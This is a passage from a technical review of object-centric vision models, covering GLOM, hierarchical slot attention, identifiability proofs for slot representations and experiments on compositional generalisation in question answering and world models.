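Hinton, who had helped to develop capsules, came to see a deeper problem with them. A capsule has to specialise in one type of part, which forces a choice about whether a car's headlight and an eye are the same type. If one capsule handles both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If two capsules handle them, the network can't use what the two parts have in common.

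*How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) proposes an alternative called GLOM but, by its own account, "does not describe a working system". GLOM divides the image into small patches and gives each one a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. The column for a patch on a nostril might hold vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All patches on the face should end up with nearly the same face vector, while their vectors one level down differ between the nose and the mouth. These islands of matching vectors are the nodes of the parse tree, so GLOM needs neither neurons that specialise in faces nor a way to assign each part to the right capsule.

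The islands form gradually. At each step, the new vector at level L is a weighted average of four contributions:

new e(L) = w₁ · up(e(L−1)) + w₂ · down(e(L+1), position) + w₃ · e(L) + w₄ · average of similar e(L) nearby

"Up" and "down" are neural networks that all columns share. The up network predicts the whole from a part, and the down network predicts a part from the whole. The down network also needs the position, because the same face vector must produce a nose in one place and a mouth in another. The last term pulls similar vectors at the same level closer together, which Hinton compares to echo chambers.

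If this worked, a person could colour the image by island at each level and see the whole hierarchy. As with slots, they would still need probes to interpret the vectors.

Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022), in *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, built a much simplified version of GLOM with two levels. Every object consisted of five ellipses, arranged as a face, a sheep or, in another test, one of twenty random shapes. A single ellipse could be almost any part of any object, so the model had to make a prediction for each ellipse that was compatible with several wholes. It then averaged similar predictions to find the whole that matched the predictions for five ellipses. This worked even when two objects overlapped heavily, but without the averaging the model failed with two objects. The model received the exact position, size and angle of every ellipse instead of pixels,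 and it trained on the correct identity and pose of each object. The experiment therefore supports Hinton's idea about grouping parts but doesn't test whether GLOM can find the parts in an image.

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022) introduced Agglomerator, a system that works on images, and claimed that its patches agree on parts and wholes at different levels. *FedPartWhole* cites later work in which Agglomerator failed on natural images like those in ImageNet.

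Modi and Rawat (2026) write in *Modern GLOM* that an implementation of GLOM has remained "elusive". They report that when they trained their earlier attempt, the Asynchronous Perception Machine, to classify images, its vectors became too similar to each other, and attempts to segment images with it met with "utter failure". They had also wrongly assumed that the layers of a transformer naturally encode parts and wholes. Their new version represents the link between a part and a whole as a constant angle between two vectors. They show a face divided into five levels, but leave the measurements to a later paper.

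### Slots at several levels

Running slot attention with different numbers of slots is a simple way to get several levels, since extra slots tend to split objects into parts. But the splits are hard to control, and *GLASS* (2024) names the ambiguity between parts and wholes as a reason slots perform poorly in later tasks.

*HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains three slot attention modules together, from coarse to fine. On COCO, the first divides the image into foreground and background with two slots, the second finds categories with six, and the third finds individual objects with eleven. All three use the same DINOv2 features. An alignment loss matches each fine slot to the most similar coarse slot, brings matched slots closer together and discourages coarse slots without a match. The modules also learn from human-drawn masks for 10% of the training images.

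These levels are not parts and wholes. The finest one is the individual person, not an arm or a hand. The labels also do nearly all the work, as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) shows:

| Training signals | Foreground and background | Categories | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, no alignment | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| Alignment only | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| Labels only | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
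| Both | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

The paper mainly compares HSA with flat models that had no labels. HSA leads SPOT by 41.5 points on foreground and background, but the gap falls to 16.8 points when SPOT is given the same labels.

Madan and colleagues also measured how well the levels nest. Containment is the fraction of a fine slot's attention that falls inside its best-matching coarse slot. From individual objects to categories, it was 86.4% for HSA and 86.3% for separately trained SPOT models. From categories to foreground and background, HSA scored 82.7%, lower than all five flat models. High containment is easy to achieve, because a large region contains most of the smaller ones anyway. HSA did better on purity, which checks whether the fine slots under one coarse slot share a category. But the flat models in that comparison had no labels, so labels could explain this lead too.

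*Hierarchical Compact Clustering Attention (COCA) for Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning* (Küçüksözen and Yemez, 2025) merges pixels into progressively larger groups over several layers, without labels. Each layer selects the most compact group it finds, hides that group's pixels and repeats the search. The next layer then merges the selected groups into larger ones. The intermediate groups could be parts of objects, but the layers work within square windows of the image, so a group may also end where its window does. Küçüksözen and Yemez evaluated the resulting object masks, which doesn't establish whether the intermediate groups correspond to parts such as wheels or legs.

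In *Light Cones For Vision*, Kartik and Shah (2026) give each object three slots, for the object, its parts and their subparts, in a geometry borrowed from relativity theory. The slots share a position but have different "times", and earlier slots can attend to more of the scene. The data are artificial sets of points in which denser regions belong to lower levels. The model assigned 48% to 66% of the points to the right level, which Kartik and Shah compare with a chance level of 33%. However, they state that about 67% of the points belong to the most common level, so always guessing that level would do at least as well.

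### Combining layers is not a hierarchy

Some models use several layers of a backbone without representing a hierarchy of parts and wholes. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate slot attention module on each of several layers of DINO, pairs up the slots whose masks overlap most, and merges them with a small neural network. The decoder receives a single flat set of slots, with no record of which slot is part of which.

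The layers don't correspond to levels of detail either. In one of the paper's examples, layer 10 puts a person and a dog in the same slot, while later layers separate the two but add some background. Combining the layers corrects both errors and gives cleaner outlines, which makes MUFASA better at finding objects but doesn't let it find their parts.

### Do the learned levels match the parts people see?

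There is very little direct evidence that the parts these models learn match the parts people see. Kartik and Shah name two datasets with human-drawn parts, COCO-Parts and PartImageNet, and say that testing on such data is essential. HSA's levels match human categories, but people supplied those categories in the labels. Madan and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because category names are human conventions that appearance alone can't reveal. The argument is weaker for parts, because whatever people call a wheel, it has a visible boundary and turns separately from the car.

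HSA offers one small hint that slots can find parts. Madan and colleagues picked out a few pictures by eye in which its slots separated the ski poles from a skier or a plate from the food on it, although the annotations didn't. They point out that the ARI counts such splits as errors, so a model could score lower for finding sensible parts.

People can divide the same object into parts in different ways, so a single set of part annotations is not a fixed human standard. Hinton describes a task in which people imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and point to the remaining corners. Most point to four, in a square halfway up, but there are six. The unfamiliar axis changes how they divide the cube into parts, and they no longer notice its right angles. A network could therefore match one human parse of an object but not another.

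## What theory proves about recovering and recombining objects

A rendered image contains a definite set of objects, because software drew it from a list of numbers describing the scene. A slot model learns to reconstruct images without access to that list, and it could do so perfectly while storing the scene in a quite different form. The true description is identifiable if every model that reconstructs the images perfectly and meets certain conditions must have recovered it. With a proof of this, people would know what a slot contains before training a probe, provided that the conditions hold.

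### Perfect reconstruction is not enough

Let z stand for the true numbers behind a scene, such as positions and colours, and let f be the generator, the unknown function that turns them into an image x = f(z). Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give a short argument for why the images alone can't reveal z. Take any reversible scrambling v of the numbers. A model that stores v⁻¹(z), and undoes the scrambling when it decodes, produces

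f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z)

which is the same image. If z holds the brightness of a cube and of a sphere, the model could store their sum and their difference. It would draw every scene correctly, although neither of its numbers describes a single object.

Even if the two brightnesses vary independently, requiring the model's numbers to be independent too is not enough to recover them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any two or more independent factors, infinitely many scramblings leave the distribution unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one. In the simplest case, two independent brightnesses follow the same bell curve around zero, and their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that curve.

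The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the well-separated models without labels.

The proof rules out only methods that assume nothing about the structure of the model and the data. Scenes of objects have a structure that a model could exploit, since most pixels show a single object.

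### Two conditions on the scene

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) use this structure in what they believe is the first identifiability proof for slots. They divide z into true slots z₁, …, z_K, one per object, and place two conditions on the generator.

The first, which they call compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one slot. The derivative ∂fₙ/∂zₖ measures how pixel n responds to small changes in slot k, so the condition is

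if ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0, then ∂fₙ/∂zⱼ = 0 for every other slot j

The same pixel may still belong to the cube in one image and to the sphere in the next.

The second condition, irreducibility, prevents one slot from describing two separate objects. Collect the derivatives of a group of pixels S in a matrix J_S. The rank of this matrix counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups S and T,

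rank(J_S∪T) < rank(J_S) + rank(J_T)

Suppose a cube can vary only in horizontal position and brightness. Each half can change in two independent ways, so each has rank 2. The whole cube also has rank 2, because its halves move and brighten together. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the cube counts as one object. If a slot instead controlled two balls that each moved independently along a line, each ball would have rank 1 and the pair would have rank 2, which is not less than 1 + 1, so the pair would not count as one object.

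By this rule, a car and its wheels are one object because the wheels travel with the car, even though they also turn. The theory therefore does not yet cover nested parts, which Brady and colleagues (2023) leave to later work.

The theorem applies to a model if it reconstructs images perfectly, its decoder lets each pixel depend on at most one slot, and its slots contain exactly as many numbers as the true ones. Each slot must then hold all the information about one object and none about the others. The objects can be statistically dependent, as cups and tables are. But the model may store the slots in any order and mix properties within a slot, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a slot keeps colour and position separate.

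### The argument with two objects

With a second object, a sphere that also has a position and a brightness, the scene is described by four numbers, and the model has two slots with two numbers each. If the first slot drew the left halves of both objects and the second drew the right halves, each set of halves could change in four independent ways, two for each object. Each slot would then need four numbers, but the model has only four in total. It could still draw the scene if both slots contributed to the same pixels, but the first condition rules that out. The only arrangement that works is therefore one object per slot.

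If the sphere is close enough for its reflection to appear on the cube, the reflecting pixels depend on the brightness of both objects, so the scene violates the first condition. A decoder that satisfies the condition can't draw this scene, and if a decoder doesn't satisfy it, the argument no longer rules out shared objects. Shadows cause the same problem. When one object partly hides another, the pixels along their border also violate the condition because they depend on both objects.

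Another difficulty is that a model's slots usually hold more numbers than the objects have properties, so a slot can describe its own object and part of a neighbour. Brady and colleagues (2023) tested for this by predicting every object's properties from every slot. Their score is the accuracy for the matching object minus the best accuracy for any other object. The probe experiments of Dittadi and colleagues did not include this check.

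They trained slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes, with 16 numbers in each slot. The subtracted part was above zero for all three kinds of model, so the slots contained information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. A mask that isolates one object therefore doesn't prove that its slot describes only that object.

The theory still made useful predictions. To measure violations of the first condition, Brady and colleagues (2023) multiplied each pixel's sensitivities to every pair of slots and added up the products:

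C = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

Of 180 models trained on artificial vectors, those that brought both C and the reconstruction error close to zero recovered the true slots. The image models also tended to separate objects better when both were low. But training a large model to reduce C directly takes too much computation, because C is built from derivatives that training would have to differentiate again.

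### From seen to unseen combinations

A model that has recovered the objects in its training images may still fail on new combinations of them. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate this with images of two balls that move up and down. The training images never show both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder draws a separate image for each slot and adds the images up:

f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + …

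For any decoder of this form,

f̂(high, high) = f̂(high, low) + f̂(low, high) − f̂(low, low)

because the extra terms cancel. All three images on the right occur in training, so a decoder that draws them correctly must also draw the fourth correctly. An unrestricted decoder could draw anything there.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained both kinds of decoder ten times, and both reconstructed the training images with very little error. The additive decoder scored 91.5 out of 100 on how well the learned numbers matched the true heights, while the unrestricted one scored 70.6. When both balls were high, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. The unrestricted decoder is an example of a model that reconstructs images well without separating the objects.

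Additivity does not guarantee that the encoder will extract the right slots from a new image. The encoder has never received an image with two high balls, so its training does not determine how it responds to one. It may return the wrong slots even though the decoder could draw the image from the right ones.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, close this gap by letting the decoder produce the missing training images. They encode two training images, build a new set of slots z′ by choosing each slot at random from one image or the other, and decode it. The encoder ĝ then has to recover the slots from the resulting image. The compositional consistency loss is the squared error

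L = ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

This only makes sense if the decoder draws new combinations correctly, since the encoder would otherwise learn from wrong images. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model with an additive decoder generalises to all combinations if it reduces both this loss and the reconstruction error to zero. The scenes must also meet the two conditions above, and the training data must include every possible state of each object, though not every combination.

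They tested this on images of two shapes that never overlap, on a black background. Each shape had a position, size, colour and type, and training covered only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. Standard slot attention doesn't have an additive decoder, because the softmax that produces its masks makes each mask depend on all the slots, so they replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each slot. The table shows the models' scores on unseen combinations, where 1 is perfect. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

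| Version of slot attention | Object properties predicted from slots | Image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed instead of random starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone made no clear difference, since the first score varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between runs. That agrees with the theory, because the encoder was still failing. Fixed starting slots help because random ones can give different slots for the same image, which makes the consistency loss hard to satisfy. The first score measures whether each slot describes its own object, but not whether it also contains information about the other object.

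The drawback is that an additive decoder can't show one object hiding another, because it adds their colours together where they overlap. The softmax masks are designed to handle this. Random recombination can also produce senseless scenes, such as one with two backgrounds and no objects.

### Letting objects interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax the ban on interaction. They assume only that different objects interact in simpler ways than the parts of one object do. The order of an interaction measures how complex it is:

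- At order 0, two slots never affect the same pixel.
- At order 1, they can affect the same pixel, but their effects simply add up. For numbers zᵢ and zⱼ from different slots, ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0.
- At order 2, one slot can change how strongly a pixel responds to another slot, but all third derivatives that involve both slots are zero.

A simple reflection fits order 2. Suppose a pixel on the cube has the value

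cube's own brightness + c · (cube's shininess) · (sphere's brightness)

The product makes this impossible for an additive decoder. But its third derivatives are zero, so the new theory allows it.

If slots interact at order n at most, the generator is a sum of separate functions, one for each slot, plus a polynomial of degree n or less that can combine numbers from different slots. This form keeps new combinations predictable because values from a small region determine a polynomial of known degree everywhere, just as two points determine a straight line.

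Brady and colleagues (2024) prove, under some further technical conditions, that a model can recover the objects and extend to new combinations for orders 0, 1 and 2. Order 0 covers the earlier theorem about slots that never share a pixel, and order 1 covers the result for additive decoders. They expect the proof to work for higher orders too. Hidden objects are still a problem, because when the cube slides in front of the sphere, a pixel switches abruptly from one colour to the other, and a low-degree polynomial can't change that sharply.

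To apply the idea, they built a transformer autoencoder without slot attention and added two penalties. One discourages each pixel from depending on several slots, and the other limits the total information in the slots. The table gives two percentages for each dataset. "Grouping" is the adjusted Rand index (ARI) when each pixel is assigned to the slot that influences it most. "Main slot" is the average share of a pixel's total sensitivity that comes from that slot. Sprites contains flat shapes that rarely overlap, while the solids in CLEVR6 cast shadows and reflect each other.

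| Encoder and decoder | Sprites, grouping | Sprites, main slot | CLEVR6, grouping | CLEVR6, main slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, each slot decoded separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot attention, transformer decoder | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformers, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, information penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
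| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

With both penalties, a general transformer separates objects about as well as slot attention does. Most of the improvement comes from limiting information. The penalty on interactions adds only a few points, and used alone on CLEVR6 it made both scores worse. The model with the highest "main slot" score on CLEVR6 can't draw the reflections, so the highest score isn't the best result. Brady and colleagues tested only whether the model separates objects, not whether it handles unseen combinations.

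### Why encoders are harder to constrain

All these guarantees come from restricting the decoder, but most successful vision models have only an encoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* that restricting the encoder instead is generally not feasible.

The theorem applies to images from a generator of the polynomial kind just described, which a correct encoder must reverse. If the images have at least d³ pixel values, where d is the number of underlying values that describe the scene, almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given image belong to the correct encoder for some permitted generator. No general rule about an encoder's derivatives can therefore separate correct encoders from wrong ones. A scene with two objects, each described by six values, needs only 1,728 pixel values to meet the condition,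 fewer than even a tiny colour image has.

A pattern remains if one considers only changes that turn one possible image into another. But using it would require knowing what images of unseen combinations look like, which the training data don't show.

An encoder can still learn from data to handle new combinations. In experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, Brady and colleagues (2025) found that encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on unseen combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models with a suitable decoder improved without additional data. One method searches for the slots from which the decoder reproduces the new image. Another trains the encoder on images that the decoder generates, much as the consistency loss does.

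### What success would require of a model without slots

The results so far give sufficient conditions for success. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) instead derives necessary conditions for models such as CLIP, which turn an image into one vector. It derives what that vector must look like for simple linear classifiers to recognise concepts in every combination.

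They require the classifiers to be correct on all combinations after training on any permitted selection, and to give the same probabilities whichever selection they trained on. With three yes-or-no concepts there are eight combinations. A permitted selection could be any five of them, or one starting combination plus the three that differ from it in a single concept. Under standard training, the image's vector must then be a sum with one part for each concept:

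vector = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

When the first concept switches from no to yes, u₁ must also change in a direction at right angles to the corresponding directions for the other concepts. A person could then read each concept without interference from the rest.

CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO only partly have this structure, but Uselis and colleagues found that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. This correlation doesn't prove that the structure causes the improvement. The requirement of identical probabilities is also strict, and they call it an idealisation. More importantly for object-centric models, the theorem explains how a single vector can keep concepts readable but doesn't solve the binding problem, because, as they acknowledge, a list of concepts doesn't record which property belongs to which object.

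### The distance from models in use

Slot models for photographs meet few of the conditions in these proofs. DINOSAUR and its successors reconstruct DINO features, and the features of a patch on the cube can depend on the sphere even when the two objects don't touch. Nobody has shown that these features satisfy the assumptions that objects are separate or interact in simple ways.

Transformer decoders that predict an image piece by piece weaken the argument further. The proofs require slots that contain everything needed to rebuild the scene, but these decoders also receive the true earlier pieces during training. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) notes that powerful decoders of this type may rely on those pieces and neglect the slots. The reconstruction error can then be low even if the slots leave out much of the scene.

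Even a transformer decoder that draws only on the slots can weaken the separation between them. In Brady and colleagues' (2024) comparison, giving slot attention a transformer decoder lowered the grouping score on CLEVR6 only slightly, from 97.0 to 95.4, but reduced the main slot's share of influence from 95.3% to 63.1%. Editing the cube's slot in such a model may therefore change the sphere as well, even though the grouping of pixels looks almost perfect.

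## Whether slots generalise better than larger models without them

The proofs hardly apply to slot models for photographs, so only experiments can show whether these models handle new combinations better than others do. The natural baseline is the backbone without slots. DINOSAUR turns a backbone's patch features into slots, but another network can use them directly, and comparing the two shows what the slots add.

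### Answering questions from slots or from patches

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 kinds of image representation by how well a separate transformer could answer questions from them. The transformer receives an encoded question and the vectors from a frozen image model, then picks an answer from a fixed list. A typical question asks how many small green objects are made of the same material as the purple cube, so the transformer has to find several objects and compare them.

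The researchers trained 684 reader networks with 2, 5 or 15 layers, and estimate that repeating the study would take about 13 years on a single graphics processor. They used three datasets of artificial scenes (Multi-dSprites, CLEVR and the textured CLEVRTex) and two of photographs (GQA and VQAv2).

With 15-layer readers, three large pretrained models without slots did about as well as the best slot models or slightly better. These were DINOv2, CLIP and the masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches. None had extra training on the test datasets, whereas the slot models had trained on each dataset's images. Some slot models came close with much less computation, because their readers had far fewer vectors to process.

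The most direct comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2, its counterpart with slots. With a 2-layer reader, slots gave better answers than DINOv2's patch features on CLEVRTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA. With five layers or more, the patch features did almost as well. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that patch features contain the necessary information in a less explicit form, which a larger reader can extract. On CLEVR, however, DINOSAURv2 did slightly worse than DINOv2, and its results depended heavily on the training settings.

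A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a single vector, and adding layers to the model that reads this vector did not make up for that. On Multi-dSprites, a 20-layer reader trained on 320,000 images for three million steps did worse than a 2-layer reader of slots trained on 40,000 images for a fifth as many steps. Several vectors per image clearly help with questions about objects, but the vectors don't have to be slots.

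Models answered questions more accurately when probes could better predict object properties, but accuracy did not track mask quality. On CLEVRTex, the slot model STEVE segmented objects poorly and had the worst reconstructions of the slot models, yet it ranked second among them at answering questions. Singh and colleagues later found a similar mismatch between mask quality and answer accuracy when language models took the slots as input.

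This study tests reasoning about several objects, not compositional generalisation.

### Objects that the training images leave out

Kapl and colleagues tested compositional generalisation in three rendered worlds: CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR (vehicles) and MOVi-C (mostly household objects). Every scene has three to six objects. Each training set has 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image, but the harder sets contain less variety. On CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the "easy" training set uses 80% of all possible objects, "medium" 40% and "hard" 20%. These shares made the test too easy on Super-CLEVR, so there they are 10%, 5% and 1%. The test scenes use only the 20% of objects reserved for testing.

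The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new combinations on CLEVRTex. SigLIP2 is a second backbone, and SigLIPSAUR2 is its version with slots. The last row is for the reader that received the true properties of every object.

| Input | Reader | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | 5 layers | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2, 256 patches | 2 layers | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
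| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 2 layers | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2, 256 patches | 5 layers | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 5 layers | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| DINOSAURv2, 11 slots | 5 layers | 85.7 | 74.3 | 56.8 |
| SigLIP2, 196 patches | 5 layers | 88.0 | 76.7 | 58.4 |
| SigLIPSAUR2, 7 slots | 5 layers | 86.9 | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| True properties | 5 layers | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the 2-layer reader, replacing DINOv2's patches with slots changed accuracy by +7.0, +12.3 and +5.6 points (calculated before rounding). With the 5-layer reader, the changes were −2.9, +3.0 and +0.1. The three extra layers raised accuracy by 15.9, 11.5 and 5.4 points with patches, but changed it by only +6.0, +2.1 and −0.1 with slots. This is probably because a deeper reader learns to group patches into objects itself, so it gains less from having them already grouped into slots.

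The other two worlds show the same pattern with smaller differences. With the 2-layer reader, the effect of slots ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points. With the 5-layer reader, it ranged from −3.5 to +0.4. On the hard version of all three worlds, slots and patches were within half a point of each other with the 5-layer reader.

Even when the 5-layer reader was given the true properties, its score on new objects fell 23 points from easy to hard, compared with 27 for slots and 30 for patches. Most of the drop caused by monotonous training data therefore occurs whatever representation the reader receives, and better slots would not prevent it.

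### What a larger model can replace

A larger model can have a larger reader or a larger backbone, and the two have different effects. Making the reader deeper helped patches only up to a point. DINOv2 scored 84.9, 70.0 and 55.2 on CLEVRTex with 10 layers and 83.8, 68.1 and 53.7 with 15, both slightly worse than with five layers. DINOSAURv2 didn't benefit from the extra layers either.

Kapl and colleagues also trained a wider 5-layer reader, with twice as many numbers per vector and a much larger hidden layer. DINOv2 patches then scored 85.3, 70.1 and 56.2 across the three difficulty levels, and seven slots scored 81.1, 68.2 and 54.5. Patches were ahead at every level, including the hard setting, where Kapl and colleagues generally conclude that slots do better.

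Adding slots, by contrast, favours the slot model. The usual seven allow for six objects and the background. With eleven, DINOSAURv2 and a 5-layer reader outperformed DINOv2 at all three difficulties, by 0.3, 4.0 and 1.4 points, while still passing on far fewer vectors. So the 2.9-point deficit on the easy setting came at least partly from having too few slots. Spare slots tend to split objects, though, so the eleven-slot version may be more accurate but harder to interpret part by part.

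The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice between slots and patches. With a 5-layer reader, plain SigLIP2 beat DINOSAURv2 at every difficulty in all three worlds, and on CLEVRTex it beat the eleven-slot version too. SigLIP2 is the larger backbone, but it was also pretrained differently, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size. Slots made little difference to SigLIP2 with this reader, lowering its accuracy by 1.1 points on easy CLEVRTex and raising it by 0.9 points on hard CLEVRTex.

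Both backbones are small by current standards, and the readers are tiny. Singh and colleagues used a far larger reader, the language model Phi-2, and found that patches beat slots. But their test used photographs and did not hold out combinations, so it doesn't show whether slots would still help with new objects when the reader is large.

### Is the advantage just compression?

Seven slots contain far fewer numbers than 256 patches, and a shorter input alone might make learning easier. To test this, Kapl and colleagues added a layer that used seven learned queries to condense DINOv2's patches into seven vectors. On medium CLEVRTex, the 2-layer reader scored 54.1 with these vectors, lower than with all the patches and far below the 71.2 it reached with slots. Grouping the patches into seven clusters with k-means gave 49.8. Expanding the slots to 256 vectors didn't improve their results. The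 advantage of slots therefore depends on how the model produces the vectors, not only on how few there are.

Because slots give the reader a shorter input, each training step takes roughly a quarter of the computation it takes with DINOv2's patches. On easy Super-CLEVR, the reader needed 1.5 times as much computation with patches to match its best accuracy with slots, and finished 3.5 points above that after three times as much. On hard Super-CLEVR, it was still less accurate with patches after three times the computation.

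These figures cover only the reader, not the 300,000 steps of slot training for each version of each dataset. That training also used images from the same rendered world as the test, whereas DINOv2 stayed frozen. Some of the slots' advantage may therefore come from adapting to these images. Giving DINOv2 the same amount of additional training on them, without adding slots, would separate the effect of the slots from that of the adaptation.

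Slots also needed fewer examples. On easy MOVi-C, patches with a 5-layer reader overtook slots only when the training set grew from about 33,000 images to the full 40,000. With a 2-layer reader, slots did better at every training-set size. The practical case for slots is therefore strongest when labelled data or computing power is scarce.

The earlier paper *Successes and limitations of object-centric models at compositional generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested a simpler case, using images that each contained one object. According to Kapl and colleagues, it held out ranges of one object's properties, such as certain colours or rotations, from training. A simple object-centric model reconstructed the held-out versions better than a model without slots did, provided that training had covered all the combinations for the other objects. This suggests that knowledge can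 carry over from one object to another. But the model had no objects to separate within an image, and reconstructing an object is a different task from answering questions about it.

### Acting on object descriptions

A robot that uses an object-centric representation must keep using it while objects move and touch each other. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. A policy, the network that chooses actions, can practise on these predictions instead of in the environment.

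Their model, DLPWM, represents each object as a "particle", a set of vectors with separate entries for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. A particle should therefore be easier to interpret than an ordinary slot, which can mix these properties. They compared DLPWM with DreamerV3, a leading world model that does not separate objects.

One test used cubes, rings and L-shaped blocks in three colours, with two of the nine combinations held out of the training data. DLPWM reconstructed the images more accurately than DreamerV3. On a measure of visible difference, where lower is better, DLPWM scored 0.066 on familiar combinations and 0.064 on new ones, while DreamerV3 scored 0.102 and 0.096. Neither model got worse on the new combinations, so the test was too easy to show a difference in generalisation. The two models were about equally accurate when predicting 15 steps ahead.

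The policies were trained on a simpler task, lifting a cube. Those that used DLPWM learned to reach for the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's policy. To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the robot's arm touched the cube. The entries for the cube's position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but had not yet moved the cube.

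A particle that changes because something else is nearby doesn't describe only its own object, and clear labels such as "position" and "appearance" did not prevent such changes. The researchers propose smoothing each particle over time to fix this. They did not correct the disturbance and retrain the policy, so it is uncertain whether the disturbance caused the failure. The experiment can't show that object-centric control fails in general, because it used a single lifting task and two training runs per policy.

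Other results suggest that object descriptions do help control. Ferraro and colleagues cite two object-centric world models, SOLD and FOCUS, that helped in tasks requiring a robot to relate objects to each other. Kapl and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot with object-centric inputs could arrange more objects than it had trained on. These results conflict with the cube-lifting result, but the tasks and models differ too much to identify the reason. None of them tests Ferraro and colleagues' original hypothesis that a policy would cope with new combinations of shape and colour.

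### More images or more combinations

If slots mostly help when data and computation are scarce, more of both might make slots unnecessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using images of single objects. They chose two properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, giving n² combinations. In training, every value appeared in exactly k combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, the network trained on 8 of the 16 combinations and had to recognise both properties in the other 8.

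A standard convolutional network trained from scratch did poorly when n was small. With three coloured digits and k = 2, its accuracy on the digit fell from nearly 100% to roughly 22% on new combinations, below the 33% expected from guessing. Each colour had never appeared with one of the digits during training, so the network may have learned to rule out that digit when it saw that colour.

Next, the researchers increased the number of images up to fourfold without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. But this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1, so every colour appeared with only one shape. Suppose all circles are red, all squares blue and all triangles green. A network that answers "circle" whenever it detects red makes no mistakes in training, and more red circles would not correct it. The result shows that more images of the same combinations can't replace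 a variety of combinations, but extra images had almost no chance of helping in this design.

The experiments that varied the number of combinations are more informative. Uselis and colleagues (2025) describe three stages:

- With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the network learned misleading features and performed at chance level on new combinations.
- With 25 to 75%, probes could recover both properties perfectly, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60 to 80%.
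- With more than 75%, the network's vectors became close to a sum of one part for each property, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets.

The middle stage is a warning about probes. A property can be perfectly recoverable from a network's activations without the network using it correctly in new combinations. (The probes trained on all combinations, including those that the network had never received.)

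Variety helps because each vector in the last stage is a sum of parts, such as one for colour and one for shape. As with additive decoders, the vector for a blue circle therefore equals the vector for a blue square plus that for a red circle, minus that for a red square. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that, when this structure is exact and the parts are sufficiently independent, a simple classifier needs only two combinations per value, such as blue, to handle all the others.

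They also tested whether large pretrained models already have this structure. They estimated the parts from each model's vectors, using only two combinations per value, and then used those parts to classify new combinations. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was perfect. Pretrained models generalised better than the network trained from scratch, and still improved when the final classifier was trained on more combinations.

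Kapl and colleagues also found that varied training data helps. Nearly all their models, with or without slots, did at least as well on new combinations after training on about 16,000 images from the more varied easy set as after training on all 40,000 from the medium set. Slots reduce the need for varied data only somewhat.

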